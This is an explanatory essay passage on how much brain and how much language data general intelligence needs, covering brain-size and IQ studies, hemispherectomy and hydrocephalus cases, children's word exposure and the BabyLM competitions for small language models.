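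## Human brains that are small, halved or compressed

Species differ in brain design as well as size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. Comparing people comes closer, because human brains share one basic design and people can take the same tests. But the brains of healthy adults differ only modestly in size. To find out whether someone can think with half the usual brain tissue, researchers have to study people who have had a serious illness or brain surgery, and these always change more than the brain's size.

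### Brain size and IQ in healthy people

Scientists have looked for a link between brain size and intelligence since at least the early 1800s. Before brain scanners, they relied on rough stand-ins such as head width. The first MRI study of healthy men, with only 20 participants, reported a correlation of 0.51 between brain volume and IQ. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so brain volume would have accounted for about a quarter of the variation in IQ.

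Later studies mostly found a weaker link between brain volume and IQ. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 samples totaling more than 26,000 people. The abstract gives the number of studies as 86, but the methods section adds 57 new studies to 86 from an earlier review. In healthy people the correlation was 0.24, which means brain volume accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in IQ. The correlation was the same in children and adults.

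This result depends on which people and tests the researchers include and how they correct for measurement error. Pietschnig and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation under 432 reasonable combinations of these choices. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and was no higher than 0.26 in three-quarters of them. The correlation has also shrunk over the years, and published correlations tend to be larger than unpublished ones, so the average may still be slightly too high. However, the most thorough intelligence tests gave a correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.19 for less thorough ones. A short test measures intelligence less precisely, which weakens its correlation with anything else.

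A single large sample avoids the problem of mixing different scanners and tests. Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, studied more than 18,000 people aged 44 to 81 from a large British health study. Each person had a brain scan and took at least one of four short tests of reasoning, speed and switching between tasks. The team estimated a g factor from the tests and found that it correlated with brain volume at 0.28 after adjustment for age and sex (95 percent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.30).

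### What a 10 percent larger brain predicts

A correlation can be converted into IQ points. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15, so the expected difference in IQ between two people is

15 × r × (difference in brain volume / standard deviation of brain volume)

The average brain volume in the UK Biobank sample was 1,168 cubic centimeters, with a standard deviation of 111. A brain 10 percent larger than average has an extra 117 cubic centimeters, or 1.05 standard deviations. With a correlation of r = 0.276, the expected difference is about 4.4 points. For people of the same sex, the expected difference is about 5 points, because brain volume varies less within each sex than in the whole sample.

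This is a small difference compared with the variation among people whose brains are the same size. Of two randomly chosen people whose brains differ in size by 10 percent, the one with the larger brain should have the higher IQ only about 60 percent of the time. Among people whose brains are two standard deviations smaller than average for their age and sex, more than a quarter should score above 100.

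The formula can fail even for differences within the healthy range. Cox and colleagues cite a difference of 1.41 standard deviations between men's and women's brain volumes. By the formula, this should give men an advantage of nearly 6 IQ points, but no such advantage appears, perhaps because differences in how the brains are organized make up for the difference in size.

The formula is much less reliable when extrapolated to a brain of half the average size. Such a brain would be 5.3 standard deviations below average, and the formula predicts an IQ of 78. It also predicts an IQ of 56 for a person with no brain. A straight line that fits the data well in the middle of the range can be badly wrong outside it. Cox and colleagues excluded anyone more than four standard deviations from the average from their UK Biobank analysis, so the smallest brain they could have included was 62 percent of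 the average size.

A healthy small brain has all the usual regions and connections on a slightly smaller scale, whereas surgery or disease can remove some regions entirely and leave others untouched. Losing half the brain could therefore have a much larger or smaller effect than the correlation suggests, depending on what is missing and when the person lost it.

### Whether size is a cause

Brain size and IQ could be correlated without one affecting the other. For example, good nutrition might increase both. Or people with high IQs might tend to have children with people who have large heads, so genes for both traits would end up in the same families.

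Comparing siblings can rule out the explanation based on choice of partners. Each child inherits a random half of each parent's genes, so genes for brain size and genes for intelligence tend to separate among siblings if they merely happen to occur in the same family. According to the abstract of *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019), earlier studies of fewer than 100 people had not found that the sibling with the larger brain tended to score higher. Samples that small could easily miss a correlation this weak. Lee and Morris (2025) report that the 2019 study found clear correlations within families, both for brain volume on MRI scans and for head circumference.

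Siblings can still differ in their health and experiences, so Lee and Morris add a genetic test. If larger brains make people more intelligent, a genetic variant that increases brain size should also raise IQ. But a variant that raises IQ doesn't have to increase brain size, because it could work in some other way, such as by changing how synapses learn. All 24 of the variants most clearly linked to larger brains were also linked to higher IQ. If the directions were random, this would happen about once in 17 million tries. Of the 243 variants most clearly linked to IQ, only 151, or 62 percent, affected brain volume in the same direction.

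Lee and Morris conclude that the link between brain volume and intelligence is probably causal, but the pattern weakened when larger studies added more variants. They suggest that brain volume may be a proxy for the real cause, possibly the number of neurons in certain critical regions. The two traits also have only a modest genetic overlap. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume* reports a genetic correlation of 0.24, based on 47,316 people for brain volume and 269,867 for intelligence.

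Another genetic study helps separate brain growth from growth in general. *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* uses inherited variants as a kind of natural experiment. Children with variants for a larger head in infancy later did better on intelligence tests, but the study found no evidence of such an effect for variants that increase weight or length at birth.

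These results mean that extra brain tissue probably helps a little when the basic design stays the same. They don't show the minimum a person needs, because nearly everyone in the studies had plenty.

### Living with one hemisphere

Some people have only one working half of the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain that includes the cortex. Most of them have had a hemispherectomy, an operation that removes one half or disconnects it from the rest of the brain. Surgeons usually perform it on children with severe epilepsy that starts in one hemisphere and disrupts the other.

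*Reorganization of the Social Brain* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2021) describes some of the best outcomes, in four adults who had the operation between the ages of 3 months and 20 years. All four had finished high school. The three without a working right hemisphere had an average IQ of 94, and the fourth, without a working left hemisphere, had scores in a similar range.

The four patients watched a short animated film in a scanner. In most people, the film activates one network of regions for thinking about what others believe or want and another for thinking about their pain. Both networks normally span the two hemispheres. In these patients, the remaining hemisphere contained versions of both, and the two networks' activity was about as distinct as in other people. The patients reported some social difficulties, such as few friends or trouble reading nonverbal signals, but none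 was consistently impaired on the tests.

These four people are far from typical, because the study excluded anyone with a history of premature birth, head injury, autism or several other conditions. Ramantani, Cserpan and colleagues (2025) give a better picture of the usual outcome in *Determinants of intellectual and developmental outcomes in a multicenter pediatric hemispherotomy cohort*. They collected test results for 296 children and adolescents who had the disconnecting form of the operation between 2000 and 2016. Half of the final tests took place within about two years of surgery. Some of the scores are developmental quotients, which compare a child's progress with what is normal for the child's age. The last column gives the shares we would expect in the general population if scores are normally distributed.

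| Outcome | Score | Share of patients | Expected in the general population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Above 85 | 11% | 84% |
| Mildly impaired | 70–84 | 16% | 14% |
| Moderately impaired | 55–69 | 22% | 2% |
| Severely impaired | Below 55 | 51% | 0.1% |

Most people who have this operation are therefore moderately or severely impaired. These patients differ from healthy people in much more than the amount of working brain, so their impairment doesn't show that half a cerebrum is usually too small for normal intelligence.

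One difference is the disease that led to the operation. Years of frequent seizures and strong medication can hold back a child's development before surgery. The essay *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence* describes a study of 33 mostly young patients whose abilities did not fall much after surgery. Many already had serious delays beforehand. Ramantani and colleagues could not directly compare their patients' scores from before and after the operation, so their figures don't show how much the surgery itself changed.

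The remaining hemisphere is often unhealthy too. In the 2025 study, children with visible abnormalities in that hemisphere had about half the odds of reaching a higher outcome category. The odds were 0.3 times as high for children with polymicrogyria, a malformation in which the cortex has too many small folds. Children whose epilepsy started later tended to do better, perhaps because they had more time to develop normally.

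Children who stayed on epilepsy medication after surgery also had about half the odds of a better outcome. Ramantani and colleagues suggest that stopping the drugs in good time may help. But doctors are more likely to continue medication when they expect further seizures, so some of this difference may be due to how ill the children were.

The diseased half may have contributed little for years before the operation, while the healthier half took over some of its work. *Discrepancy Between Cerebral Structure and Cognitive Functioning*, a review by Nahm, Rousseau and Greyson (2017), reports that doctors noticed decades ago that patients improved more when surgeons removed the whole hemisphere than when they left the parts that looked normal. A good recovery shows that the remaining hemisphere, together with the parts of the brain outside the cerebrum, is enough for whatever the patient can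 do afterward. Because the removed half was already diseased, it doesn't show that people can lose a healthy hemisphere without consequences.

Even successful patients do not recover everything. Patients usually have some weakness or paralysis on the side of the body opposite the missing hemisphere. Kliemann's three patients without a working right hemisphere averaged 100 on verbal tests but only 84 on perceptual ones, which include puzzles with shapes and patterns. The four healthy people tested for comparison averaged 104 and 95. With only three patients, the size of the gap is uncertain, but a normal verbal score does not guarantee that other abilities are normal. *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence* cites a follow-up study in which only 5 of 24 patients over 18 had paid jobs.

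### Born with one hemisphere, or losing it as an adult

A few people have lacked one hemisphere since before birth, usually because of a problem with its blood supply. They are better evidence about learning, since they never had a second hemisphere to learn with. Nahm and colleagues describe a girl who was three when doctors discovered that she had no right cortical hemisphere. At ten she attended an ordinary school and could ride a bicycle and roller-skate. They also describe a 36-year-old man who found out after a headache that his left hemisphere was almost entirely missing. He worked in a security department and had normal language, but some trouble with fine movements of his right hand.

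These descriptions mostly lack detailed test scores, and doctors are more likely to publish surprising cases. Another boy with the same condition, who also had hydrocephalus, had low cognitive ability and needed a support teacher at school. Nahm and colleagues collected their examples to argue that standard neuroscience has trouble explaining them, so their review is a list of striking successes and gives little evidence of how common they are. Still, the girl and the man seem to have learned language and everyday skills with roughly half the usual cortex.

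Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, examined a middle-aged man six years after surgeons disconnected one of his hemispheres following a massive stroke. They describe him as high-functioning. In his remaining hemisphere, activity in seven networks was more closely linked than in 20 healthy people. He had spent decades learning with both hemispheres, so his case shows how much brain it takes to keep and use abilities, which may be less than it takes to acquire them.

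According to Nahm and colleagues, most patients also seem to keep their memories of their own lives after a hemispherectomy, even if they have the operation as adults. But the evidence is mostly passing remarks by doctors, and Nahm and colleagues found no peer-reviewed publication that directly examined how patients retain these memories. One proposed explanation is that both hemispheres store the same memories, which would mean that a system that needed no backup could hold a person's memories in much less space. Nahm and colleagues doubt this explanation because some kinds of memory seem to depend on one side of the brain.

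### The student with "virtually no brain"

A much more extreme claim comes from cases of hydrocephalus. In this condition, fluid can't drain from the ventricles, the chambers inside the brain that it normally circulates through, so they swell and press the surrounding tissue against the skull. Doctors treat the condition with a shunt, a tube that carries the excess fluid away.

In 1980, *Science* published "Is Your Brain Really Necessary?", an article by Roger Lewin that was closer to a magazine feature than a research paper. It described the work of John Lorber, a British pediatrician who had scanned hundreds of people with hydrocephalus. One was a university student with an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics who, in the article's words, had "virtually no brain". The student's cortex was supposedly only about a millimeter thick.

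People have since repeated the story as evidence that someone can be highly intelligent with 5 percent of a normal brain. If this were true, it would lower the human brain's upper bound on the minimal scale of general intelligence by a factor of 20. The biochemist Donald Forsdyke went further and suggested that people might store their memories outside the body.

Lorber did publish his data, contrary to a common criticism. That criticism appears in *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence* and in Neuroskeptic's *"Is Your Brain Really Necessary?", Revisited*, a blog post about Forsdyke's argument. The 1980 article had little data to check, but Nahm and colleagues cite a 1983 publication by Lorber that describes the student and several other patients. Jackson and Lorber then published a paper on measuring such brains, *Brain and Ventricular Volume in Hydrocephalus* (1984).

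The case looks much less extreme in the later publications. According to the review by Nahm and colleagues, the 1984 paper reported that the student's brain volume was 56 percent of normal. A girl with an IQ of 123 had 61 percent, and six people with less severe hydrocephalus had between 70 and 90 percent. People with hydrocephalus often have enlarged heads, so a thin layer of tissue can contain more brain than it appears to on a scan. However, the measurements included some structures besides the two hemispheres, so the hemispheres may have lost more volume than these percentages indicate.

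If a skull were a sphere with a capacity of 1,500 cubic centimeters, a one-millimeter layer lining the inside would have a volume of about 63 cubic centimeters, or roughly 5 percent of an average brain. Lorber's later estimate for the student was therefore about ten times the amount implied by the story of the one-millimeter cortex.

The scans are another reason for doubt. *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence* summarizes criticisms by the anthropologist John Hawks, who points out that CT scanners in the 1970s could not accurately measure a layer one millimeter thick, let alone show that it was equally thin everywhere. A normal cortex is only about two millimeters thick, so even a correct reading of one millimeter would not mean that 95 percent of the cortex was gone.

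Hawks also questions how Lorber found his patients. Of the 687 people Lorber scanned, 16 had fluid in more than 90 percent of the skull, and half of these had an IQ of 100 or more. Half of healthy people also score above 100, so if the sample were representative, the most severe form of the disease would have no effect on the typical patient's IQ. That is hard to believe, because the condition leaves many people severely disabled. It is more likely that Lorber looked for surprising cases and so found a disproportionate number of people who did well.

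Accounts of the student also differ. In the popular version, a doctor sent him to Lorber because his head seemed slightly large, which Hawks finds an implausible reason for an expensive scan. Nahm and colleagues give a more plausible account, in which the student sought help at 20 for a hormonal problem that affected his physical development, began having occasional seizures at 23, and had an IQ of 130 at age 25.

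### Compressed tissue and missing tissue

Even with a correct estimate of brain volume, we would not know how many neurons the student had. Neuroskeptic observes that in scans of similar patients most of the gray matter, which contains the cell bodies of the cortex, seems to be intact and in the right place. The missing part appears to be the white matter underneath. Some of its fibers may still be there but packed more tightly, because the fluid has pressed on them slowly for years.

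If this is right, these people still have far more of their neurons than their scans suggest, and hydrocephalus is better evidence about how much wiring a brain needs than about how many neurons it needs. But the idea remains a guess. Neuroskeptic knew of no detailed post-mortem study of brain tissue from such a patient.

The results of treating hydrocephalus in infancy provide some evidence that the brain tissue is compressed. Nahm and colleagues describe a group of 54 of Lorber's patients who had extreme hydrocephalus as babies, with no more than 10 millimeters of tissue between the fluid and the skull. After doctors put in shunts, 21 of the 54 showed no sign of the condition on scans. One boy had only 3 millimeters of tissue at seven weeks of age and an IQ of 135 at ten. Babies' brains are still growing, so some of the recovery must have been normal growth. But such a complete recovery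 would be surprising if most of the neurons had died.

People who truly lack both hemispheres do far worse. In hydranencephaly, fluid fills the space where the hemispheres should be, and only scraps of cortex may remain. *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence* describes these children as profoundly disabled, with few surviving more than a few years. Nahm and colleagues emphasize that some are more aware of their surroundings than doctors expect. Neither account includes anyone with hydranencephaly whose intelligence was close to normal.

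### Later cases often cited in support

In the best-known recent case, published in *The Lancet* in 2007, Lionel Feuillet and colleagues described a French civil servant, married with two children, who had enormous ventricles. His IQ was 75, lower than that of about 95 percent of people, although many took the case as support for Lorber. Nahm and colleagues give his IQ as 70. A figure of 84 also circulates, but that was only his score on the verbal part of the test.

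His job and family don't show that his abilities were normal either. *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence* argues that people with a low IQ can often manage well in a familiar routine with help from others, but struggle when they face something new. Since general intelligence includes the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, an ordinary life is weaker evidence of it than good scores on a wide range of tests.

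A 2012 paper by de Oliveira and colleagues seemed to provide another case of severe hydrocephalus with normal intelligence, and Forsdyke cited it as independent support for Lorber. The journal has since retracted the paper. According to Nahm and colleagues, it seemed to describe the same man as the *Lancet* report. *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence* adds that the brain images in the 2012 paper came from elsewhere, and that the most dramatic one was labeled as showing a patient with severe mental and physical impairments. At least four publications had relied on the 2012 paper.

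Nahm and colleagues describe a more convincing example of normal intelligence, a 44-year-old woman with very severe hydrocephalus whose case was published in 2008 and 2009. She had an IQ of 98, spoke seven languages and worked as an administrator for a government agency. Her case makes it plausible that a severely deformed brain can work normally, but it doesn't show that a brain with very few neurons can, because her neurons weren't counted.

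### How far the upper bound falls

Evidence from hemispherectomy and from people born with one hemisphere suggests that general intelligence requires at most about half the human cortex, together with the cerebellum and the deeper parts of the brain. Half the cortex has roughly 8 billion neurons and 7 × 10¹³ synapses. This is enough for an IQ in the normal range, at least in the most successful cases. The student's reported brain volume of 56 percent of normal would not lower the bound, even if neurons had been lost in proportion to volume.

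Halving the synapse count barely changes an estimate of how many parameters an artificial network needs, because the number of parameters equivalent to one synapse is so uncertain. These cases matter more for the comparison with apes. A whole chimpanzee cortex has nearly as many neurons as one human hemisphere should have, yet some people with one hemisphere finish high school and hold ordinary conversations. The comparison is rough, because nobody has counted these patients' neurons and they grew up among people who taught them to speak and read. Still, it adds to the evidence that the number of cortical neurons alone poorly explains the gap between chimpanzees and people.

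The poor outcomes in the 2025 study do not set a lower bound on the brain size needed for general intelligence, because a child whose remaining hemisphere is diseased may fail to develop normally even though a healthy hemisphere of the same size would have been enough. Hydranencephaly shows that human intelligence depends on the cortex, but this dependence reflects how functions are divided within the human brain.

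Recovery after brain damage doesn't show that engineers could build a much smaller system from the start. *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence* notes that developers can often shrink an artificial network after training, even though a network of the smaller size would have learned poorly from scratch. The man who lost a hemisphere after a stroke is like the network that shrank after training, so his case is weak evidence about whether he could have become the same person with one hemisphere from birth.

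People born with one hemisphere show that half a human brain can also be enough for learning. But their single hemisphere developed under genetic instructions that evolved for a complete human brain, and it had most of the usual types of cells and connections, so they did not start with a small, simple brain. To use this result, an engineer would need to know which features of that hemisphere made the learning possible.

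No well-documented case shows normal intelligence with a tenth or a twentieth of the usual number of cortical neurons. A neuron count after death in someone like the woman who spoke seven languages could show whether the bound should be lower than half the usual number. If most of the neurons were present, the person's scans would be evidence of how much pressure a brain can survive, but would not lower the bound.

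## How many words children hear and how many language models need

Neuron and synapse counts don't show how much experience a system needs to use its capacity. Language is the easiest part of human experience to count. The usual estimate is that an English-speaking child hears up to 100 million words by about age 13, while developers train large language models on 1 trillion to 10 trillion words.

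### From a day's recording to 100 million words

For a study published in 1995, Betty Hart and Todd Risley's team visited each of 42 American families for an hour a month, recorded the visits and transcribed them by hand. According to LENA (2016), which makes a wearable recorder for this kind of research, the visits covered about 0.25 percent of each child's waking hours.

A child wears LENA's recorder in a special T-shirt for up to 16 hours. Software then counts the words adults speak near the child, including words not addressed to the child, according to *Relations among Socioeconomic Status, Perceived Stress, and the Home Language Environment*. The software identifies adult and child speech with over 75 percent accuracy, so the counts are approximate. In *Mapping the early language environment using all-day recordings and automated analysis*, Gilkerson, Richards and colleagues (2017)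 used this method to collect 3,213 recordings, each 12 hours long, from 329 children aged 2 to 48 months.

*Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses both studies to estimate that children hear 3 to 7 million words a year, or about 8,000 to 19,000 a day. That is 39 to 91 million words over 13 years, so 100 million is the top of the range, rounded up. This calculation leaves out reading and assumes that the rate stays the same after age four, when the 2017 recordings stop.

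Frank gives wider bounds, from 100,000 words a month in homes with little talk to a million in homes with a lot. At those rates, a five-year-old would have heard between 6 million and 60 million words. Someone who reads two or three books a week for much of their youth might reach 400 million words by age 20.

Children become fluent long before they have heard 100 million words. Most speak in full sentences by the age of three or four, when they have heard roughly 10 to 30 million words at the rate Wilcox and colleagues give. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, estimate that children have heard about 50 million words by the age of five, when they process grammar much as adults do. That is more than the 15 to 35 million implied by Wilcox and colleagues' rate, but still within Frank's bounds.

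### Quiet homes, talkative homes and overheard speech

Families differ greatly around these averages. In one group of children aged two to four, children heard from about 3,200 to 45,500 adult words per day, with a mean of around 18,000. At those rates, the totals over 13 years would range from 15 million to more than 200 million words. Gilkerson and colleagues found that children in poorer families heard fewer words on average, but families with similar incomes also varied widely.

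Estimates also depend on how researchers record families. *A Naturalistic Home Observational Approach to Preschoolers' Language, Cognition, and Behavior* lists studies with averages from 972 to 2,729 adult words an hour, based on recordings of ten minutes to 12 hours. Short recordings can exaggerate the total because families may talk more while researchers are filming. Infants who were recorded both ways heard two to four times as many nouns per minute in hour-long videos as in day-long audio.

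Researchers also disagree about whether overheard speech should count. Bazin and colleagues cite studies of children learning English in which speech addressed to the child was important and overheard speech had little effect. They also cite a study of the Tsimane, a farming and foraging people in Bolivia, whose children hear very little speech addressed to them. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* reports that such cultural differences are large but have little or no effect on how quickly children learn to talk. If so, children probably learn a good deal from overheard speech. If they don't, they learn from even fewer words than the recorders pick up.

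### A gap of three to six orders of magnitude

The table compares the estimates for people with the training data of three well-known language models. Some figures are in words and others in tokens, but the difference hardly matters when comparing orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

| Learner | Words or tokens |
|---|---|
| Child aged 4 | 12–28 million |
| Child aged 13 | 39–91 million |
| Keen reader aged 20 (Frank's upper bound) | 400 million |
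| GPT-3 (2020) | 500 billion |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1.4 trillion |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 15 trillion |

Frank (2023) estimated that language models receive three to five orders of magnitude more words than people do. The low end compares models with well-read adults, and the high end compares them with children who hear little speech. The gap has since widened because training sets have grown. *BabyBabelLM* (Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues, 2025) gives fewer than 100 million words for a person growing up and more than 10 trillion for a current model, a gap of at least five orders of magnitude. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) gives 10 million to 100 million words for children and often 1 trillion to 10 trillion for models, a gap of four to six orders of magnitude.

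The Transmitter gives the ratio as 1,000, but this seems to be a mistake. A trillion words is 10,000 times 100 million, and the article's own example, a baby who hears 200 million words a day until age 13, also adds up to about a trillion.

### Whether the comparison is fair

A large language model learns much more than one native language. Wilcox and colleagues note that the training text usually includes dozens of languages, and that 17 percent of Llama 3's was computer code. Without the code, more than 12 trillion tokens remain. Even if only one percent of all the training text were useful for learning everyday English, that would be 150 billion tokens, or 1,500 times what a 13-year-old has heard.

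Differences in factual knowledge are harder to adjust for. Models can answer questions about medicine, law and history that no child could, and they have to learn those facts from their training text. Frank points out that adults can pass most of the tests given to language models in 2023, despite having encountered far less language. But no single adult knows everything a large model does, so models need some of the extra text to learn those additional facts.

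The amount of text developers use also differs from the amount a model needs for a particular ability. Developers keep adding data because it keeps improving the model overall, and a model may have learned English grammar long before training ends. Frank adds that researchers often give models complex reasoning problems but give children simple tasks with plenty of help.

Children and models also learn under different conditions. Models receive text already divided into words, while children have to find the words in a stream of sound. But children have their senses, other people to interact with and whatever structure they inherit. A controlled test can give a model as many words as a child hears and measure what the model learns, but it can't remove all these differences.

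### The BabyLM competitions

BabyLM is a yearly competition that began in 2023 to test learning from human-sized amounts of text. Teams train a model on no more than 100 million words in the "Strict" track or 10 million in "Strict-Small". The organizers supply a collection of text, but teams may substitute their own. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 version of the larger collection has 28 million words of transcribed conversations with children. Most of the rest comes from children's stories, film subtitles and the Simple English Wikipedia.

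The main grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50 percent. Other benchmarks test everyday knowledge and the ability to track objects as they move between boxes. For a set of tasks called GLUE, the model gets additional training on examples of each one. One task is to judge whether "some boys play sports" follows from "three tall boys are playing soccer".

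The 2023 winner, ELC-BERT, scored 85 percent on BLiMP when trained on 100 million words and 80 percent when trained on 10 million. Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about two trillion tokens of text, scored 84 percent. Llama 2 can do much that ELC-BERT cannot, so BLiMP evidently doesn't measure most of what the extra data provides. On GLUE, Llama 2 scored 84 percent and ELC-BERT 78 percent, even though only ELC-BERT had additional training on the tasks.

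ELC-BERT was also trained on its 100 million words more than 450 times, or over 45 billion words counting repeats. Wilcox and colleagues retrained it with only 20 passes and found that its scores dropped slightly. Since 2025, the organizers have limited entries to about ten passes because, they argue, children don't hear everything hundreds of times.

The most successful approach so far is GPT-BERT, which won both text-only tracks in 2024. It learns both by predicting the next word, as GPT models do, and by filling in words hidden anywhere in a sentence, as BERT models do. It scored 81 percent on BLiMP with 10 million words and 86 percent with 100 million. Bazin and colleagues note that only about a tenth of its training text was speech addressed to children. A third came from Cosmopedia, which was written by a larger language model, so GPT-BERT may have benefited indirectly from far more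 than 100 million words.

In 2025, the organizers retrained GPT-BERT on the standard collection under the ten-pass limit, and no new entry in the Strict track beat it. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-BERT's best version averaged 63.0 percent on language tasks and the winning entry 58.4 percent. In Strict-Small, the winner scored 58.3 percent and GPT-BERT's best version 57.3 percent. Models that used more computation did not clearly do better in either track. The 2026 competition added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

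### Easy sentences first

Adults speak to toddlers in short sentences and give beginners easy books. Many BabyLM teams have therefore sorted their training text from simple to complex, a method called curriculum learning. It was the most popular approach in 2023 and 2025, but Wilcox and colleagues found that it brought only marginal gains in 2023. One team that year tried several ways to measure difficulty, and none improved results consistently.

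The idea goes back to Jeffrey Elman, who reported in 1993 that a small network could learn sentences with embedded clauses only if it started with simpler sentences or a limited memory. In 1999, Douglas Rohde and David Plaut used more realistic sentences and found that holding back the complex ones could make learning worse.

Other ways of controlling the order, which don't withhold complex sentences from the model, have worked better. The Transmitter describes a 2024 entry that kept the sentences in place but changed which words the model had to fill in, beginning with nouns and verbs. This improved results in several languages. The winner of the 2025 Strict-Small track kept adjusting which words to hide according to how hard they were for the model to predict.

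### How close the models are to human grammar

A score of 86 percent on BLiMP is close to that of individual adults, who score nearly 90 percent. But the combined judgments of the 20 people who took the test were right 96 percent of the time, and Bazin and colleagues suggest that the combined score may be a fairer standard.

The models do much worse on some rarer constructions. To turn "the boy who is smiling can sing" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front. A learner who moved the first auxiliary verb would produce "is the boy who smiling can sing?" Children learn the correct rule even though they rarely hear sentences that distinguish it from the simpler one. Bazin and colleagues report that small models hardly beat chance on tests of question formation, and that training them on 50 million words instead of 10 million did not help.

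Wilcox and colleagues drew a more favorable conclusion from the 2023 results. They looked separately at the BLiMP items on constructions that linguists consider hard to learn from examples, including questions of this kind, and found that models did about as well on them as on the rest. The tests Bazin and colleagues describe are better evidence because they target the disputed constructions more closely. Models can so far learn most, but not all, of English grammar from the number of words a child hears.

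The kind of text seems to matter less than we might expect. In one comparison that Bazin and colleagues cite, models trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children got the same BLiMP score as models trained on as much Wikipedia text, though another comparison favored child-oriented text. Most of the learning happens early, since going from 10 million to 100 million words usually adds only a few points.

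### Models trained on one child's surroundings

The BabyLM collection mixes text from many sources, so it differs from what any one child hears. Feng and colleagues used transcripts of videos recorded from the point of view of children aged 6 to 36 months in 20 English-speaking homes. They trained some models on a single family's transcripts and others on mixtures of several families' transcripts. The models were two sizes of GPT-BERT and two of GPT-2, an older OpenAI design.

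The largest set of transcripts from one family had about 725,000 tokens, and all 20 families' transcripts together had 2.8 million. At 3 to 7 million words a year, the largest set is about what a child hears in one to three months, so the study tests learning from only a sample of each child's experience.

On a grammar test limited to words that young children know, models trained on data from a single family averaged 55 to 58 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Models trained on all the families' data combined scored 63 to 67 percent. Scores on everyday knowledge stayed at about 50 percent regardless of how much family data the models were trained on. Models trained on up to 200 million words of GPT-4-written conversations, which may cover a wider range of topics, scored higher on everyday knowledge.

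Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families could differ by several points. The variety of sentence structures and the amount of speech from both child and caregiver were among the best predictors of the scores. Feng and colleagues also checked whether the words their models predicted well were the ones children learn early. They found some relationship, but word frequency predicted children's learning at least as well.

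### Grammar needs less data than general reasoning

Jumelet and colleagues distinguish formal competence (knowledge of a language's rules and patterns) from functional competence (the ability to understand and use language in the world). Small models are much better at formal competence. The table shows some 2026 BabyLM scores from two papers. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) describes a model with 12 million parameters. The best model in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) ranked sixth of 55 in the Strict track when the paper was written.

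| Model | Training words | Grammar (BLiMP) | Everyday knowledge | Tracking objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | None | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| GPT-2 | 10 million | 65% | 51% | 19% |
| Looped GPT-BERT | 10 million | 71% | 49% | 16% |
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 75% | 54% | 17% |
| Brasoveanu and colleagues' best | 100 million | 79% | 60% | 21% |

The 60 percent score on everyday knowledge was the highest in the Strict track at the time. Each question only requires choosing the more plausible of two situations.

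Object tracking comes closest to a reasoning test, but its scores are unreliable. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) reports that some models score about 42 percent before any training, because the scoring method favors answers of a certain length or with common words. The models also did best on the items with the most moves, which should have been the hardest. Brasoveanu and colleagues did three training runs that differed only in their random starting point, and one scored 34 percent while the other two scored 21 percent.

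Different skills also benefit from different text. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) found that models trained on the BabyLM collection learned grammar better, while models trained on the same amount of text from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* were often better at tracking objects. There may be no single number of words that is enough for language, let alone for intelligence.

BabyLM hardly tests the ability that most interested Frank, doing an unfamiliar task after a brief explanation. Large language models can often do this from instructions or a few examples, without further training. Charpentier and colleagues considered testing BabyLM entries this way but concluded that models trained on so little data could not do it reliably. GLUE doesn't test this ability because the models get up to 10,000 training examples for each task, whereas a child learning a board game gets a few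 minutes of explanation. Charpentier and colleagues also describe a study of whether models can detect when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation, for instance by saying something irrelevant. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

Charpentier and colleagues cite research in which the circuits for learning from examples in a prompt appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is 25 to 50 times the BabyLM limit, but thousands of times fewer than the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3. These circuits are only one step toward general reasoning, and another design might develop them sooner.

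Children show that fewer than 100 million words can be enough for general intelligence in a learner with a human brain and everything else a child experiences. Nobody has shown that a network can become generally intelligent from so little text, and the failures so far don't prove that it's impossible. A BabyLM entry that could learn a new board game from its rules would be much stronger evidence that it's possible than one that scored a few points higher on BLiMP.

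## What the word count leaves out: senses, interaction and inheritance

A child who has heard 100 million words has also spent years looking, touching and moving around, with a brain that evolution had already shaped. Word counts include none of this. If the missing inputs are large enough, children may not learn from less data than language models do.

### Bytes through the eyes

Yann LeCun argues that a young child has taken in at least as much data as the largest language models, nearly all of it through the eyes. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, lists the steps of an early version:

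1. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds.
2. Each eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibers, and each fiber carries about 10 bytes per second.
3. The two eyes have therefore delivered about 10¹⁵ bytes.
4. A large language model trains on about 10¹³ tokens. At two bytes per token, that is 2 × 10¹³ bytes.

On these figures, the child has received about 50 times as much data as the model. LeCun has since been more cautious. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he told a conference in Paris in 2026 that a four-year-old has seen about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as all the text on the internet. This lower figure works out to about one byte per fiber per second.

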